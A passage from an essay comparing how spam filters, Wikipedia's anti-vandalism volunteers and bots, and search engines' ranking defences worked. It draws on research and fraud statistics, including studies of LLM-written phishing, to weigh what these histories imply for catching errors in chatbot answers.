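A classifier then examines the message itself. Engineers train it on many emails that people have labelled as spam or good mail, and it works out which features are more common in each. The simplest version, called naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose half the messages reaching the classifier are spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. The word "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of good mail, so finding it multiplies the odds by 10. "Winner" appears in 15% of spam and 0.5% of good mail, so finding it multiplies them by 30. A message with both words therefore has odds of 300 to 1 of being spam, a probability of about 99.7%.

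Providers set a high threshold because losing a job offer is worse than seeing an advertisement. At a 99% threshold, the filter removes this message. If the spammer adds the word "agenda", which appears in 1% of spam and 10% of good mail, the odds that the message is spam fall to 30 to 1, or about 97%, and it gets through. Real spammers padded their messages with innocent words like this. Later classifiers adjusted the weights of all the words together, and could halve the amount of spam that got past the filter.

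Spam filters need newly labelled messages, and users supply the labels. Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 people had received and labelled by hand, and did not update the filter for many months. A decade later, its Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. Users can also report spam by clicking a button, but Rao and Reiley found that only 6% of Yahoo's users had ever marked a message as spam. The other 94% still benefited, because a provider can use one person's report to protect everyone else about to receive the same message.

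This arrangement would be hard to copy for hallucinations. Users recognise spam in a second and are nearly always right, but finding out that an LLM's answer is false may take an hour in a library, so reports would be fewer and less reliable. An LLM provider can still collect corrections and use them to improve the model, but it cannot expect its users to supply accurate labels as steadily and easily as Hotmail's users did.

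Spammers also kept changing their methods. In 2003 about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised ordinary letters as computer codes that mail programs displayed as normal text. Once filters began checking for the codes, spammers stopped using them, and the trick had disappeared by 2004. Over the same period another trick, which broke up suspicious words with invisible tags, grew from 7% to 15% of spam because it was harder to detect. Spammers then put their text into images, and when filters began matching the images, they varied each copy slightly. Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well on old mail but became less effective within a week of going into use.

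Tests of old and new filters on old and new mail found no clear sign that spam was getting harder to catch. But a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on mail only a few weeks older. Email providers limited the harm by constantly updating their filters, and the spam would have come back if they had stopped.

Legislation helped less. The US CAN-SPAM Act took effect at the start of 2004, and two months later the share of users who trusted email less because of spam peaked at 62%. That share fell within a year, but spam volume grew over the same period, which suggests the law was not the reason for the fall. Spammers could work from abroad and were hard to trace, and many were already committing fraud, so a new offence did little to deter them.

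### What filtering cost

Rao and Reiley estimate that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including spending on defences and the time people wasted. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in roughly $200 million worldwide, so society lost about $100 for every dollar they earned. Spam was still this costly after more than ten years of work on filters, which people overlook when they remember only that their inboxes became tolerable.

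Filters also lose genuine mail. In 2003, 30% of email users worried that a filter might block a message meant for them. By 2007, 46% of users said they never or almost never looked in their spam folder. Some of them must have missed messages they wanted without finding out, so they couldn't complain about the loss as they could about spam they saw.

Spam filtering helped concentrate email in a few large companies. The three largest webmail providers grew from 55% of the market to nearly 85%. They also attracted users with plenty of free storage and well-designed websites, but spam gave them a large advantage. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees new attacks early and can spread the cost of its engineers over all of them, while a small provider has to buy protection or do without.

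People who run their own mail server face the further problem that a new server has no reputation, so the large providers have good reason to distrust it. Its owner has to set up authentication correctly, check that the IP address has no bad history from a previous user, and keep it off the blocklists. Even then, a large provider may put the mail in a spam folder. In the 1990s a university department or a hobbyist could run a server with little trouble. Fallows predicted in 2003 that stopping spam would make email more regulated, monitored and closed, and that is largely what happened.

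Most users accepted this trade, many without knowing about it. But it weakens the idea that society adapted to spam without giving up much. If LLM companies reduce errors by collecting corrections from very many users, the largest companies may gain a similar advantage.

### Fraud that gets past the filter

Filters are best at stopping mail that spammers send in bulk. They have had less success with phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away a password or bank details. Between 2005 and 2007, the share of email users who had received pornographic spam fell from 63% to 52%, while the share who had received a request for personal financial information barely changed, from 35% to 36%.

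The most costly email frauds now involve very few messages. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 24,768 cases with losses of $3.05 billion. That is about $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for each of the 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing. For that much money, a criminal can spend a day on one email, and a blocklist that works by detecting large volumes of messages will probably not stop it. Sometimes criminals even send the email from a company's real account after breaking into it, so the email passes authentication.

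Complaints to the centre reached about 1,009,000 in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The Nigerian prince scam that Gates used as an example of successful learning is a form of advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of a large one. The FBI received 7,762 complaints about this type of fraud in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2023, but losses grew from $135 million to $156 million. Most people ignore the Nigerian prince emails, but enough still fall for similar stories to sustain this kind of fraud.

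Much of the money now goes to frauds that avoid email. Cryptocurrency investment scams took $7.2 billion in 2025, and they typically begin with a text message, a social media contact, an advertisement or a dating app, where email filters cannot block them. Better filters may have pushed some criminals towards these channels, although the FBI's figures are not enough to confirm this. Victims' judgement also offers limited protection. In 2025, agents in an operation to find victims of ongoing fraud warned 3,780 people, 78% of whom had not realised they were being cheated.

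These figures depend on people choosing to report a crime, and more people may do so as the centre becomes better known. Phishing complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, which might reflect better filters or might only mean that people no longer bother to report phishing. Even so, society has dealt with most bulk junk mail, but reported losses have risen too much for it to have dealt with online deception as a whole.

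The 2025 report was the first to count AI-related complaints. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which adds that the FBI thinks the true numbers could be higher. Losses from AI-related business email compromise were just over $30 million, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, or about 1% of all losses from that crime. But victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it. They may realize afterwards that a celebrity video was fake, but a well-written email from a supposed supplier gives no hint of whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

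### Filters against fluent text

A better estimate of how often criminals use LLMs comes from the emails themselves. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that the security company Barracuda had detected. Nobody can be sure who or what wrote a given email, so the researchers checked their detection software on mail from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which they assumed people had written. The share of this mail that the software wrongly labelled as AI-written showed how far to trust it on later mail.

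Hao and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages came from LLMs by April 2025. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 papers on LLM-written phishing, cites a much higher figure from an industry report, which found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. Hao and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because they checked it against older mail, while "signs of AI use" is a loose standard.

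Their sample consists of emails that Barracuda had already caught, so it cannot show how many LLM-written messages escaped, but it does show that filters could still catch fluently written spam. The criminals mostly used LLMs to polish their English and to produce many versions of the same message. Varying the text makes copies harder for a filter to recognise, but it doesn't hide the server that sent them. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried about AI spam as long as it remained text, and was more concerned that people's voices could be imitated cheaply.

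Losses so far fit this fairly calm view. Business email compromise cost $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Anyone could use a chatbot in those years, so losses should have risen much faster if fluent text alone were enough to get past existing defences.

Personal detail makes phishing emails more dangerous than polished writing does. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Some employees received a general message written by a person or an LLM. For others, a program searched the web for their email address, used an LLM to write a short profile of them, and generated a message to match, such as an invitation to a conference in their field. A researcher also wrote 100 personalized messages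 by hand.

The general messages had similar click rates, 4.1% for those written by a human and 3.7% for those written by an LLM. For the personal messages, the rates were 24% for the human's and 10% for the LLM's. Each LLM message cost about three cents and took 45 seconds of computing time, while the researcher needed seven minutes per message. LLMs thus make it cheap to send thousands of people the kind of personal attack that criminals once had to reserve for a few valuable targets.

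The difference may be somewhat smaller than these averages suggest. Most people who got a general message had no public information online, and they may differ from those who did. Among 600 employees who had such information but received a general message for comparison, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across groups. On the other hand, the university had warned everyone that a test was coming, and the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics processor. A criminal with a better model and unsuspecting targets would probably get more clicks.

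*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its phishing emails, which LLMs wrote using social media posts, scored 75% to 92% for personalisation, compared with 8.6% for real phishing emails from an industry archive. The gaps were widest on measures that depend on knowing the victim, which suggests that information about the victim mattered more than fluent writing. However, LLMs did the scoring, and the study didn't measure whether people would have clicked.

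The German researchers had arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, so the click rates measure only how people responded. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages. This is a poor result for defences based on the sender, since the emails came from plausible outside domains with no record of abuse and were too few to look like a bulk mailing. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* similarly argues that filters tuned to suspicious links and known domains are no longer enough.

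The test was also unusually hard for the filter because the links led to a harmless training page, where a program checking for malware or a fake login form would have found nothing wrong. Czybik and colleagues say that once someone had noticed the campaign, the reused sender names would have been enough to block the rest of it. Defences based on the sender therefore still work against criminals who reuse names, domains or servers, as large campaigns usually must. But they offer little protection to the first people a new campaign reaches, or to the target of a one-off attack.

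Those people need defences that work after they click. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough, and limiting what each account can access. They consider these controls more reliable than training, on which the evidence is mixed. An AI agent that reads email for its owner needs similar limits, because someone may write a message to trick it.

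Banks can also stop a fraud after the victim has believed the email. In 2025 the FBI asked them to freeze payments in 3,900 cases, and they stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. In one case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had frozen that account a month earlier, after a fraud against a home buyer in Missouri, and it alerted the city's bank in time to recall the money. Because the criminals had used the same account twice, the quality of the writing in either email made no difference.

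## How Wikipedia removed vandalism and what it cost

Email providers try to stop spam before anyone reads it, but Wikipedia publishes most edits at once, and volunteers and their programs remove the bad ones afterwards. Its founders had first tried Nupedia, an encyclopedia in which experts wrote the articles and reviewers checked them before publication. Nupedia released only two new articles between October 2001 and April 2003. By May 2003 Wikipedia had about 130,000 articles, according to *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004).

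### Why repairs were easy

The public history of each Wikipedia article records the time of every edit and the username or internet address of the person who made it. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one, which editors call reverting. A volunteer can therefore remove crude vandalism, such as three sentences of abuse, with a click, which takes less effort than typing it. Spam, by contrast, takes more effort to deal with than to send.

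Plausible falsehoods still take longer to check than to insert. A vandal can change a birth year in five seconds, but anyone who doubts the new year has to look it up.

Volunteers can also track new edits. A public page lists the latest changes across the site, and a "watch list" alerts users when someone edits an article they follow. Viégas and colleagues thought watch lists might explain why repairs were so fast. People who followed a page got to know its regular editors and looked closely at edits from unfamiliar names.

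### The path of one bad edit

Suppose a student replaces the introduction to the article on giraffes with an insult about a classmate. An edit filter first checks the new text for patterns common in vandalism, such as certain swear words, and can block the edit if it finds one. This insult contains no swear words, so it appears on the page.

ClueBot NG, a program that two Wikipedia users created in 2010, examines the edit next. It uses a neural network trained on past edits to score how much a new one looks like vandalism. If the score is high enough, the bot automatically reverts the edit and warns the student, faster than any person could.

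The bot's developers have to choose how bad an edit's score must be before the bot removes it. They face the same trade-off as the designers of spam filters, since a stricter bot removes more vandalism but also more good edits. A developer gave the false positive rate as 0.25% in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a page where volunteers discussed the bot's trial. At that rate, the bot removed more than half of all vandalism.

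If the insult gets past the bot, it reaches volunteers called patrollers, who check recent changes. Some use tools such as STiki, which ranks edits by how suspicious they look, using the wording, the time and the editor's record. A patroller can revert the edit and warn the student. Administrators may block editors who continue after several warnings, and can also restrict who may edit an article that vandals often attack.

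Anyone with the giraffe article on their watchlist can still catch the insult. After that, Wikipedia depends on an ordinary reader noticing it and being willing to fix it. Few insults last that long, but a changed date is much more likely to, because it contains no suspicious words and a patroller with hundreds of edits to review may not check the date.

### How quickly volunteers and bots repaired pages

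Viégas and colleagues measured how long Wikipedia took to repair mass deletions, defined as edits that left a page at least 90% smaller than its previous maximum size. They found 3,574 of these in Wikipedia's records up to May 2003, and half lasted less than three minutes. Some of the deletions seemed well meant, so the researchers also picked out 47 that left a particular obscenity on the page. Half of those lasted less than two minutes, but the average was 1.8 days.

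The average is much higher because a few of the obscene pages stayed up for a long time. The 47 pages were up for a combined total of about 85 days, and the half that were repaired fastest accounted for only about 40 minutes of that. So there can be a good deal of lasting damage even when a typical repair takes two minutes. The repair time also doesn't measure how many people saw the damage.

In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues estimated how often readers opened damaged versions of articles between September 2002 and October 2006. They estimated the views of each version by combining a sample of server logs from spring 2007 with older traffic figures. They counted a version as damaged if someone later restored an earlier one and either left a comment about vandalism or used an anti-vandalism tool. Three people checked a sample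 of reverted versions by hand. About 77% of the versions labelled as damaged were actually damaged, and the method had found 62% of the damaged versions in the sample, so the results are rough.

By this measure, 188 million of 51 billion page views, or about one in 270, were of damaged articles. Editors or bots repaired 42% of the damage before more than about one person had seen it. But 11% of incidents lasted for more than 100 views, and 1,260 (0.06%) lasted for more than 10,000.

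In the most viewed incident, someone deleted the entire text of the article "Message", then the top Google result for that word. People opened the article about 120,000 times during the 35 hours it stayed blank. Popular articles are not necessarily well guarded. People edited "Message" only about once every 19 days, and across Wikipedia the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edited it.

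Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that the chance of seeing a damaged page rose about 14-fold from 2003 to mid-2006, after allowing for changes in how editors described their repairs. Repairs had not slowed since 2004, so the likely cause was an increase in vandalism. The chance then dropped sharply after anti-vandalism bots came into wide use. The researchers suspected that the bots had stopped the growth, but they had only a few months of data.

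Better evidence on bots comes from four outages of ClueBot NG in the first half of 2011, each lasting days or weeks. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared these periods with normal ones. The outages probably had little to do with how many vandals were active, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages but eventually reverted the ones they had missed. Volunteers, including those who used review software, whom Geiger calls "cyborgs", could therefore do the bot's work, but much more slowly.

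Bots seem to help less with problems that require judgement. *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* (Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how long it took to fix 4,473 quality problems that someone had already detected in Wikipedia articles. Problems were fixed faster when more people worked on the article, whether or not they had edited it before. The number of bots editing the article had no effect on its own, but extra people helped more when more bots were active.

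Fixes took longer when editors cited Wikipedia's policies to justify what they did. The citations may not have caused the delay, since people who are already arguing have more reason to quote the rules. But the result suggests that this work needed people, and that Wikipedia could not speed it up just by adding bots and rules.

### Falsehoods that lasted

Studies of repair times include only damage that somebody found, so they probably miss more false statements than insults. Priedhorsky and colleagues had three judges classify 308 incidents of damage. At least two judges saw nonsense in 53% of the incidents, offensive text in 28% and false information in 20%. The judges had particular trouble agreeing on false information, which at least one of them saw in 126 incidents but all three saw in only 28.

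Readers are even less likely to recognise it, because they usually open an article to learn about something they don't know well. In an article about Japanese customs, an editor changed the translation of *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both translations are correct, but only "inside" fitted the article, and a reader needed to know Japanese well to see why.

The best-known falsehood of Wikipedia's early years concerned John Seigenthaler, a retired journalist who had worked for Robert Kennedy. On 26 May 2005 someone posted a biography that linked Seigenthaler to the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy. The Signpost (2005), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that an editor corrected a spelling mistake in the text three days later, but the accusation stayed up for months.

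The false biography stayed up for 132 days, Seigenthaler wrote in *Wikipedia Contains Many False Entries*. A friend noticed it, and websites that copied Wikipedia's articles kept it for about three weeks after Wikipedia removed it. Brian Chase, a manager at a delivery company in Nashville, wrote it. He said it was a joke on a co-worker and that he had thought Wikipedia was a "gag" encyclopedia, according to Susan Page's report for USA Today, *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*.

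Wikipedia then tightened its rules. From January 2006 only logged-in users could create articles, and from November 2007 trusted volunteers checked each new one. Wikipedia also experimented with holding back edits to some articles, especially those about living people, until someone had reviewed them. Seigenthaler was better placed to bring about such changes than most people with a false biography, because he had once run the editorial page of USA Today, which published his complaint.

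The checks on new articles usually worked quickly. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles about people or things that did not exist, all of which volunteers had flagged and deleted. Volunteers flagged 90% of them within an hour of the first check, but about 1% survived for more than a year. A hoax that got through its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

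Some hoaxes that escaped early detection were accepted as fact. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, held Wikipedia's official "good article" status for about five years. A nonfiction book included Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up Aboriginal god from another hoax article. Most hoaxes did less damage. Of those that lasted at least a week, half got no more than about three views a day, though 24 got more than 10,000 views in total. Hoaxes are also a much smaller problem than vandalism of existing articles, according to *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023). However, these findings can't account for hoaxes that volunteers never found.

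Kumar and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise a hoax just by reading it. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with real articles that looked similar, then asked online workers to pick the hoax in each pair without looking anything up. The workers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own program was right on 86% of the same pairs.

The program did better because it used information that the workers could not see, such as the author's previous edits and how often other articles mentioned the subject. When the researchers limited it to the articles' appearance, its score fell to 47%, about as good as guessing, because they had matched the articles on appearance. The workers tended to trust longer articles that looked like typical Wikipedia pages. Fifteen years after Wikipedia began, people were still poor at spotting a well-made hoax by eye,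 so user learning probably does not explain Wikipedia's success.

### The cost to volunteers

Wikipedia received about 280,000 edits a day in spring 2007. Priedhorsky and colleagues assumed that it takes 30 seconds to decide whether an average edit is damaging. At that rate, checking every edit once would take about 2,300 hours a day, or five minutes from each of 28,000 people. Bots reduce this work, but *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) describes volunteers, especially patrollers, as the main defence against false information on the site. Controlling vandalism still takes a large amount of unpaid work, which people overlook when they remember the problem as having gone away.

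Bots that remove vandalism also revert some edits by people who meant well. Even at a false positive rate of 0.25%, these mistakes can make up a noticeable share of a bot's reverts, because most edits are not vandalism. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, roughly the share of damaged versions that Priedhorsky and colleagues found. A bot that catches half of the vandalism would revert 2,500 bad edits. If it also reverted 0.25% of the other 95,000, it would remove about 240 good edits, which is nearly 9% of all its reverts.

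ClueBot NG's developer said that most of the edits the bot mistook for vandalism were of poor quality in some way. Newcomers are especially likely to make such edits because they don't yet know the rules, and a revert may be the first response they get. Human editors also reject a lot of each other's honest work. In 2009 they made nearly 900,000 reverts that they did not label as vandalism repairs, not counting reverts of their own edits.

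Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't bite the newbies*, analysed 400,000 revisions to see how reverts affected the editors whose work was removed. Reverts strongly discouraged editors, and did the most harm when a very experienced editor reverted a new one. Wikipedia still gained more good work from reverting than it lost by driving people away.

Halfaker, Geiger, Morgan and Riedl were more pessimistic about the long run in a 2013 paper. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had peaked in 2007 and fallen by about a third by 2013. They argued that newcomers were about as likely to mean well as before, but that editors rejected more of their work, often with semi-automatic tools, and fewer newcomers stayed. In their view, the tools and rules that helped Wikipedia deal with vandalism had made it harder to replace the volunteers who left. Other causes probably contributed,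 such as a shortage of obvious subjects that still lacked an article, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to stricter quality control.

Readers had little reason to notice the loss of editors. The Signpost (2014) reported complaints about a shrinking workforce and "crushing bureaucracy" at a time when page views were holding up. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013) argued that the tools could stop crude vandalism, but that false information still got into articles that no experienced editor was watching. It predicted that the problem would get worse because fewer editors were looking after a growing number of articles. The volunteers now also have to deal with text written by LLMs.

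### How outsiders came to accept Wikipedia

Wikipedia's reputation improved for reasons that had little to do with vandalism. In December 2005, soon after Seigenthaler's complaint, the journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica. It asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles without telling them which encyclopedia each came from. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica.

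Britannica objected in 2006 that many of the supposed errors were not errors and that Nature had sent reviewers extracts and rearranged text instead of complete articles. Nature refused to withdraw the comparison. By Nature's own count, Wikipedia had about a third more errors, though people often remember the result as a draw. The comparison covered only science articles, which probably attract knowledgeable editors, so it is weak evidence that biographies like Seigenthaler's are accurate.

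Schools and universities learned to use Wikipedia without fully trusting it. In 2007 the history department at Middlebury College in Vermont told students they could consult Wikipedia but not cite it. Several students in a Japanese history course had made the same mistake about a 17th-century rebellion, and their professor traced it to a Wikipedia article. One student described a similar rule to Project Information Literacy, that Wikipedia is a good place to start research but a bad place to finish it.

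This rule is sensible because students can follow it even if they can't recognise a false statement. They only have to go on to another source, which they can often find in Wikipedia's footnotes. But the rule doesn't protect people who stop at the article, as someone looking up a fact out of curiosity usually will.

### What a private chatbot answer lacks

The Middlebury professor became suspicious because several students who had read the same page made the same mistake. If they had asked a chatbot, they might have made different mistakes, and the professor would have had less reason to look for a common source.

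The shared page also lets one alert reader protect everyone who reads it later. Suppose one reader in 1,000 notices a certain error and fixes it. If 100,000 people open the Wikipedia article, an average of about 1,000 will see the error before someone removes it, and the other 99,000 will read the corrected version. If 100,000 people instead get the same error in private chatbot answers, about 100 will notice it, but unless the provider acts on their complaints, the other 99,900 will be misled.

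Patrollers can't look through other people's chatbot conversations for mistakes, and most users would not want them to. A chatbot answer also has no author whose earlier edits could raise suspicion. Kumar and colleagues' program used such edits, among other evidence, to outperform human readers. A user who doubts an answer has only the text and whatever sources the chatbot provides.

Chatbot errors are also harder to undo. A volunteer can restore the last good version of a Wikipedia article without knowing anything about the subject, but a chatbot's false answer often has no earlier correct version. The provider may have to change the model or the sources it uses, which may affect other answers. But an improved model can correct errors on thousands of subjects at once, which no Wikipedia volunteer can do.

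Wikipedia also had volunteers who could catch what its bots missed. When ClueBot NG stopped working, any volunteer could see the edits it would have caught, and they eventually cleaned them up. But if an AI provider's checks miss a false answer in a private chat, usually only the user can catch it.

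## Whether search users learned to check rankings

Using a search engine was the closest thing to asking a chatbot before LLMs. In both cases, a person, usually alone, asks a company's program a question and has to decide how far to trust the reply. If practice teaches people to be careful with such programs, some sign of it should have appeared in the past 25 years or so of searching. Rank, meaning a result's position on the page, is the obvious thing to be careful about, because a false page can rank high.

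### Secretly reordered results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. In the first round, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. They may have trusted Google's order, or the first result may have been better.

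In a second round, with 22 students, a program secretly reordered Google's results for some of them. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything. Other people then judged how promising each result looked from its title and summary.

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) describes the same experiment more fully. The following totals combine its click counts for the normal and swapped groups, including only cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. Students chose the more promising result 34 times out of 36 when it was on top, but only 9 times out of 24 when it was second. Students therefore often passed over the more promising result because the other was ranked above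 it.

Students did notice when the results were much worse. Those in the reversed group looked further down the page, and their average click position moved from 2.7 to 4.0. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues), a paper by several of the same researchers using the same design, found that this extra care did not fully make up for the bad ranking, and students were less successful. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) similarly found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the page.

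The Cornell sample was small, and many of the clicks came from the same few people, so the exact proportions are unreliable. Trusting Google's order was also fairly sensible, since in the unaltered rankings the judges preferred the first result to the second in 36 cases and the second to the first in 20. The judges rated the results for relevance, not truth. A student misled by the swapping of two results still got a page that Google had ranked second. Trust in rank does more harm when a dishonest site has reached the top, or when every result is bad.

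### Whether that trust faded

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students at a German university and reported the results in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Rank still influenced where the students looked, but relevance now had much more influence on what they clicked. The result Google ranked first got about 80% of the clicks in its usual position, about 55% when the researchers moved it to second place, and still about half when they reversed the page and put it last.

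This could mean that people had learned to look past rank, but most of the students were studying library and information management or a similar subject, and they may have taken courses on web searching. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task, so they may have given high marks to whatever they had just clicked on. In the Cornell experiment, outsiders rated the results. Rank also still influenced some clicks, since students in the reversed group sometimes chose results near the top that nobody in the normal group had chosen.

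Surveys of the general public show even less sign of growing caution. In 2004, 68% of American search users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information, and Search Engine Watch's *Survey* (2005) reported that 19% did not trust them. In 2012, the share who called them fair and unbiased was 66%, according to Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012). That year, 73% said all or most of the information they found was accurate.

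Over the same period, the share of users who were very confident in their own searching rose from 48% to 56%. Yet about four in ten said they had found contradictory results and could not work out which were correct. Among adults under 30, who searched more often than older people, 72% called search engines fair and unbiased, compared with 54% of users aged 65 and over. If experience with search engines made people wary of them, the younger group would more likely be the less trusting one.

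These answers don't prove that people were naive. Slightly over half of users said search results had become more relevant, and if they were right, their steady trust may have been reasonable. "Fair and unbiased" is also vague, since someone may believe Google treats websites fairly without believing everything it finds. But some students did treat rank as evidence of truth. *Young people give Google, other top brand search results too much credibility* (White, 2010) describes a Northwestern University study in which many students clicked only on the top results for their assignments. Eszter Hargittai, one of the researchers, said many assumed a page was credible because Google had put it first.

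### How search engines defended the top of the page

Early search engines gave much weight to the words on a page, so a site could climb the rankings by repeating popular words. Google's founders also used links. Their method, PageRank, counts a link as a vote for the page it points to, and votes from pages with many votes count for more. In the usual version, every page gets a small minimum score and passes on 85% of its total score, split equally among the pages it links to.

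A spammer can exploit this by building a link farm, a large group of pages that exist only to link to another site. Suppose 1,000 such pages each have the minimum score of 1 and link only to one online shop. Each passes on 0.85, so the shop's score rises from 1 to 851. A program can generate the pages in minutes, but the engine has to find them among billions of others. Link spam of this kind is probably the most common forbidden way to gain rank, according to *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), which values the whole search optimisation industry, most of it legal, at $80 billion.

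Google responded by changing how it ranked pages. Its Panda update of February 2011 pushed down sites full of thin, mass-produced articles, and its Penguin update of April 2012 pushed down sites that used artificial links. Google estimated that Panda noticeably changed the results of nearly 12% of American searches and that Penguin changed about 3% of searches in English. These changes helped users, most of whom had probably never heard of link farms.

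Spammers also adapted. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones", from October 2022 to September 2023. About every two weeks, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They looked especially for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader follows them to a shop. A site that earns money this way may gain more from climbing the rankings than from testing products, because readers who trust a search engine tend to trust whatever it ranks first.

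Most of the product reviews that the search engines returned contained affiliate links, though only a small share of product reviews on the web did. On average, pages nearer the top had more of these links and more repetitive text. Google changed its ranking system substantially eleven times during or shortly before the study. The updates reduced the spam for a while, but the researchers concluded that the search engines seemed to be losing to spammers.

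Google objected that the study covered only product reviews, which are a poor guide to the billions of other searches it handles (Fortune, 2024). A Google representative also pointed to the paper's finding that Google's results had improved somewhat since the study began, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Both points are fair. Affiliate links also don't make a review dishonest, since careful product testers need an income too. The study is good evidence that spammers recover from updates in the profitable area of product reviews, but it provides little evidence about whether searches for medical facts had become less reliable.

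In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of subjects. They ran 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media, in October 2023 and again in March and September 2024. Only about a third of the pages Google returned for a search still appeared in its results about five months later. Yet the websites' average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.782 to 0.792. Google had completed five major updates in the meantime, which may have had little effect on quality or may have kept it from falling. The scores rate whole websites, so they don't reflect false pages on good sites or true pages on bad ones.

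Google was still fighting search spam in late 2026. *User First Intelligence* (2026) lists Google spam updates in August and September. It also cites trade press reports that since September Google has been showing altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company said 5% to 20% of the pages such programs collected were altered. If the reports are right, outsiders will find it harder to measure whether search is improving. Some manipulators have moved on to planting pages for chatbots, and *GEOHunter* (2026) points out that this method doesn't need a human to read the page.

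Google also created a new kind of error by putting a single answer in a box above the results, as it did with India's "ugliest language". According to an online textbook from Lumen Learning, a program picks some of these answers from web pages, and the search expert Danny Sullivan called them the "One True Answer". The textbook gives the harmless example that 12 men have landed on the moon, which Google took from the question-and-answer site Quora. It also links to a report on a much worse answer about American presidents and the Ku Klux Klan. Google can remove a mistaken box for everyone, but it may learn of the mistake only after someone complains publicly.

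### Teaching people to leave the page

Some people learned to judge websites well, but mostly through their work. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), the education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar sites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

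The historians and students tended to stay on each site, where they judged its design, its references and its "About" page, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and looked up what others said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. It works for people who know little about the subject, because they only need to find out who is behind a page and what better-known sources say about them. The fact-checkers also looked over a page of search results before choosing a result, instead of taking the first.

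Schools can teach students to check online sources, to some extent. In a 2022 trial across an American school district, Wineburg and co-authors compared 271 high school students who had six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading with 228 who had their normal classes. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. But they knew their teachers wanted them to check, and a test in class can't measure whether they kept checking at home. The need for lessons is also evidence that people don't learn the skill just by using search engines.

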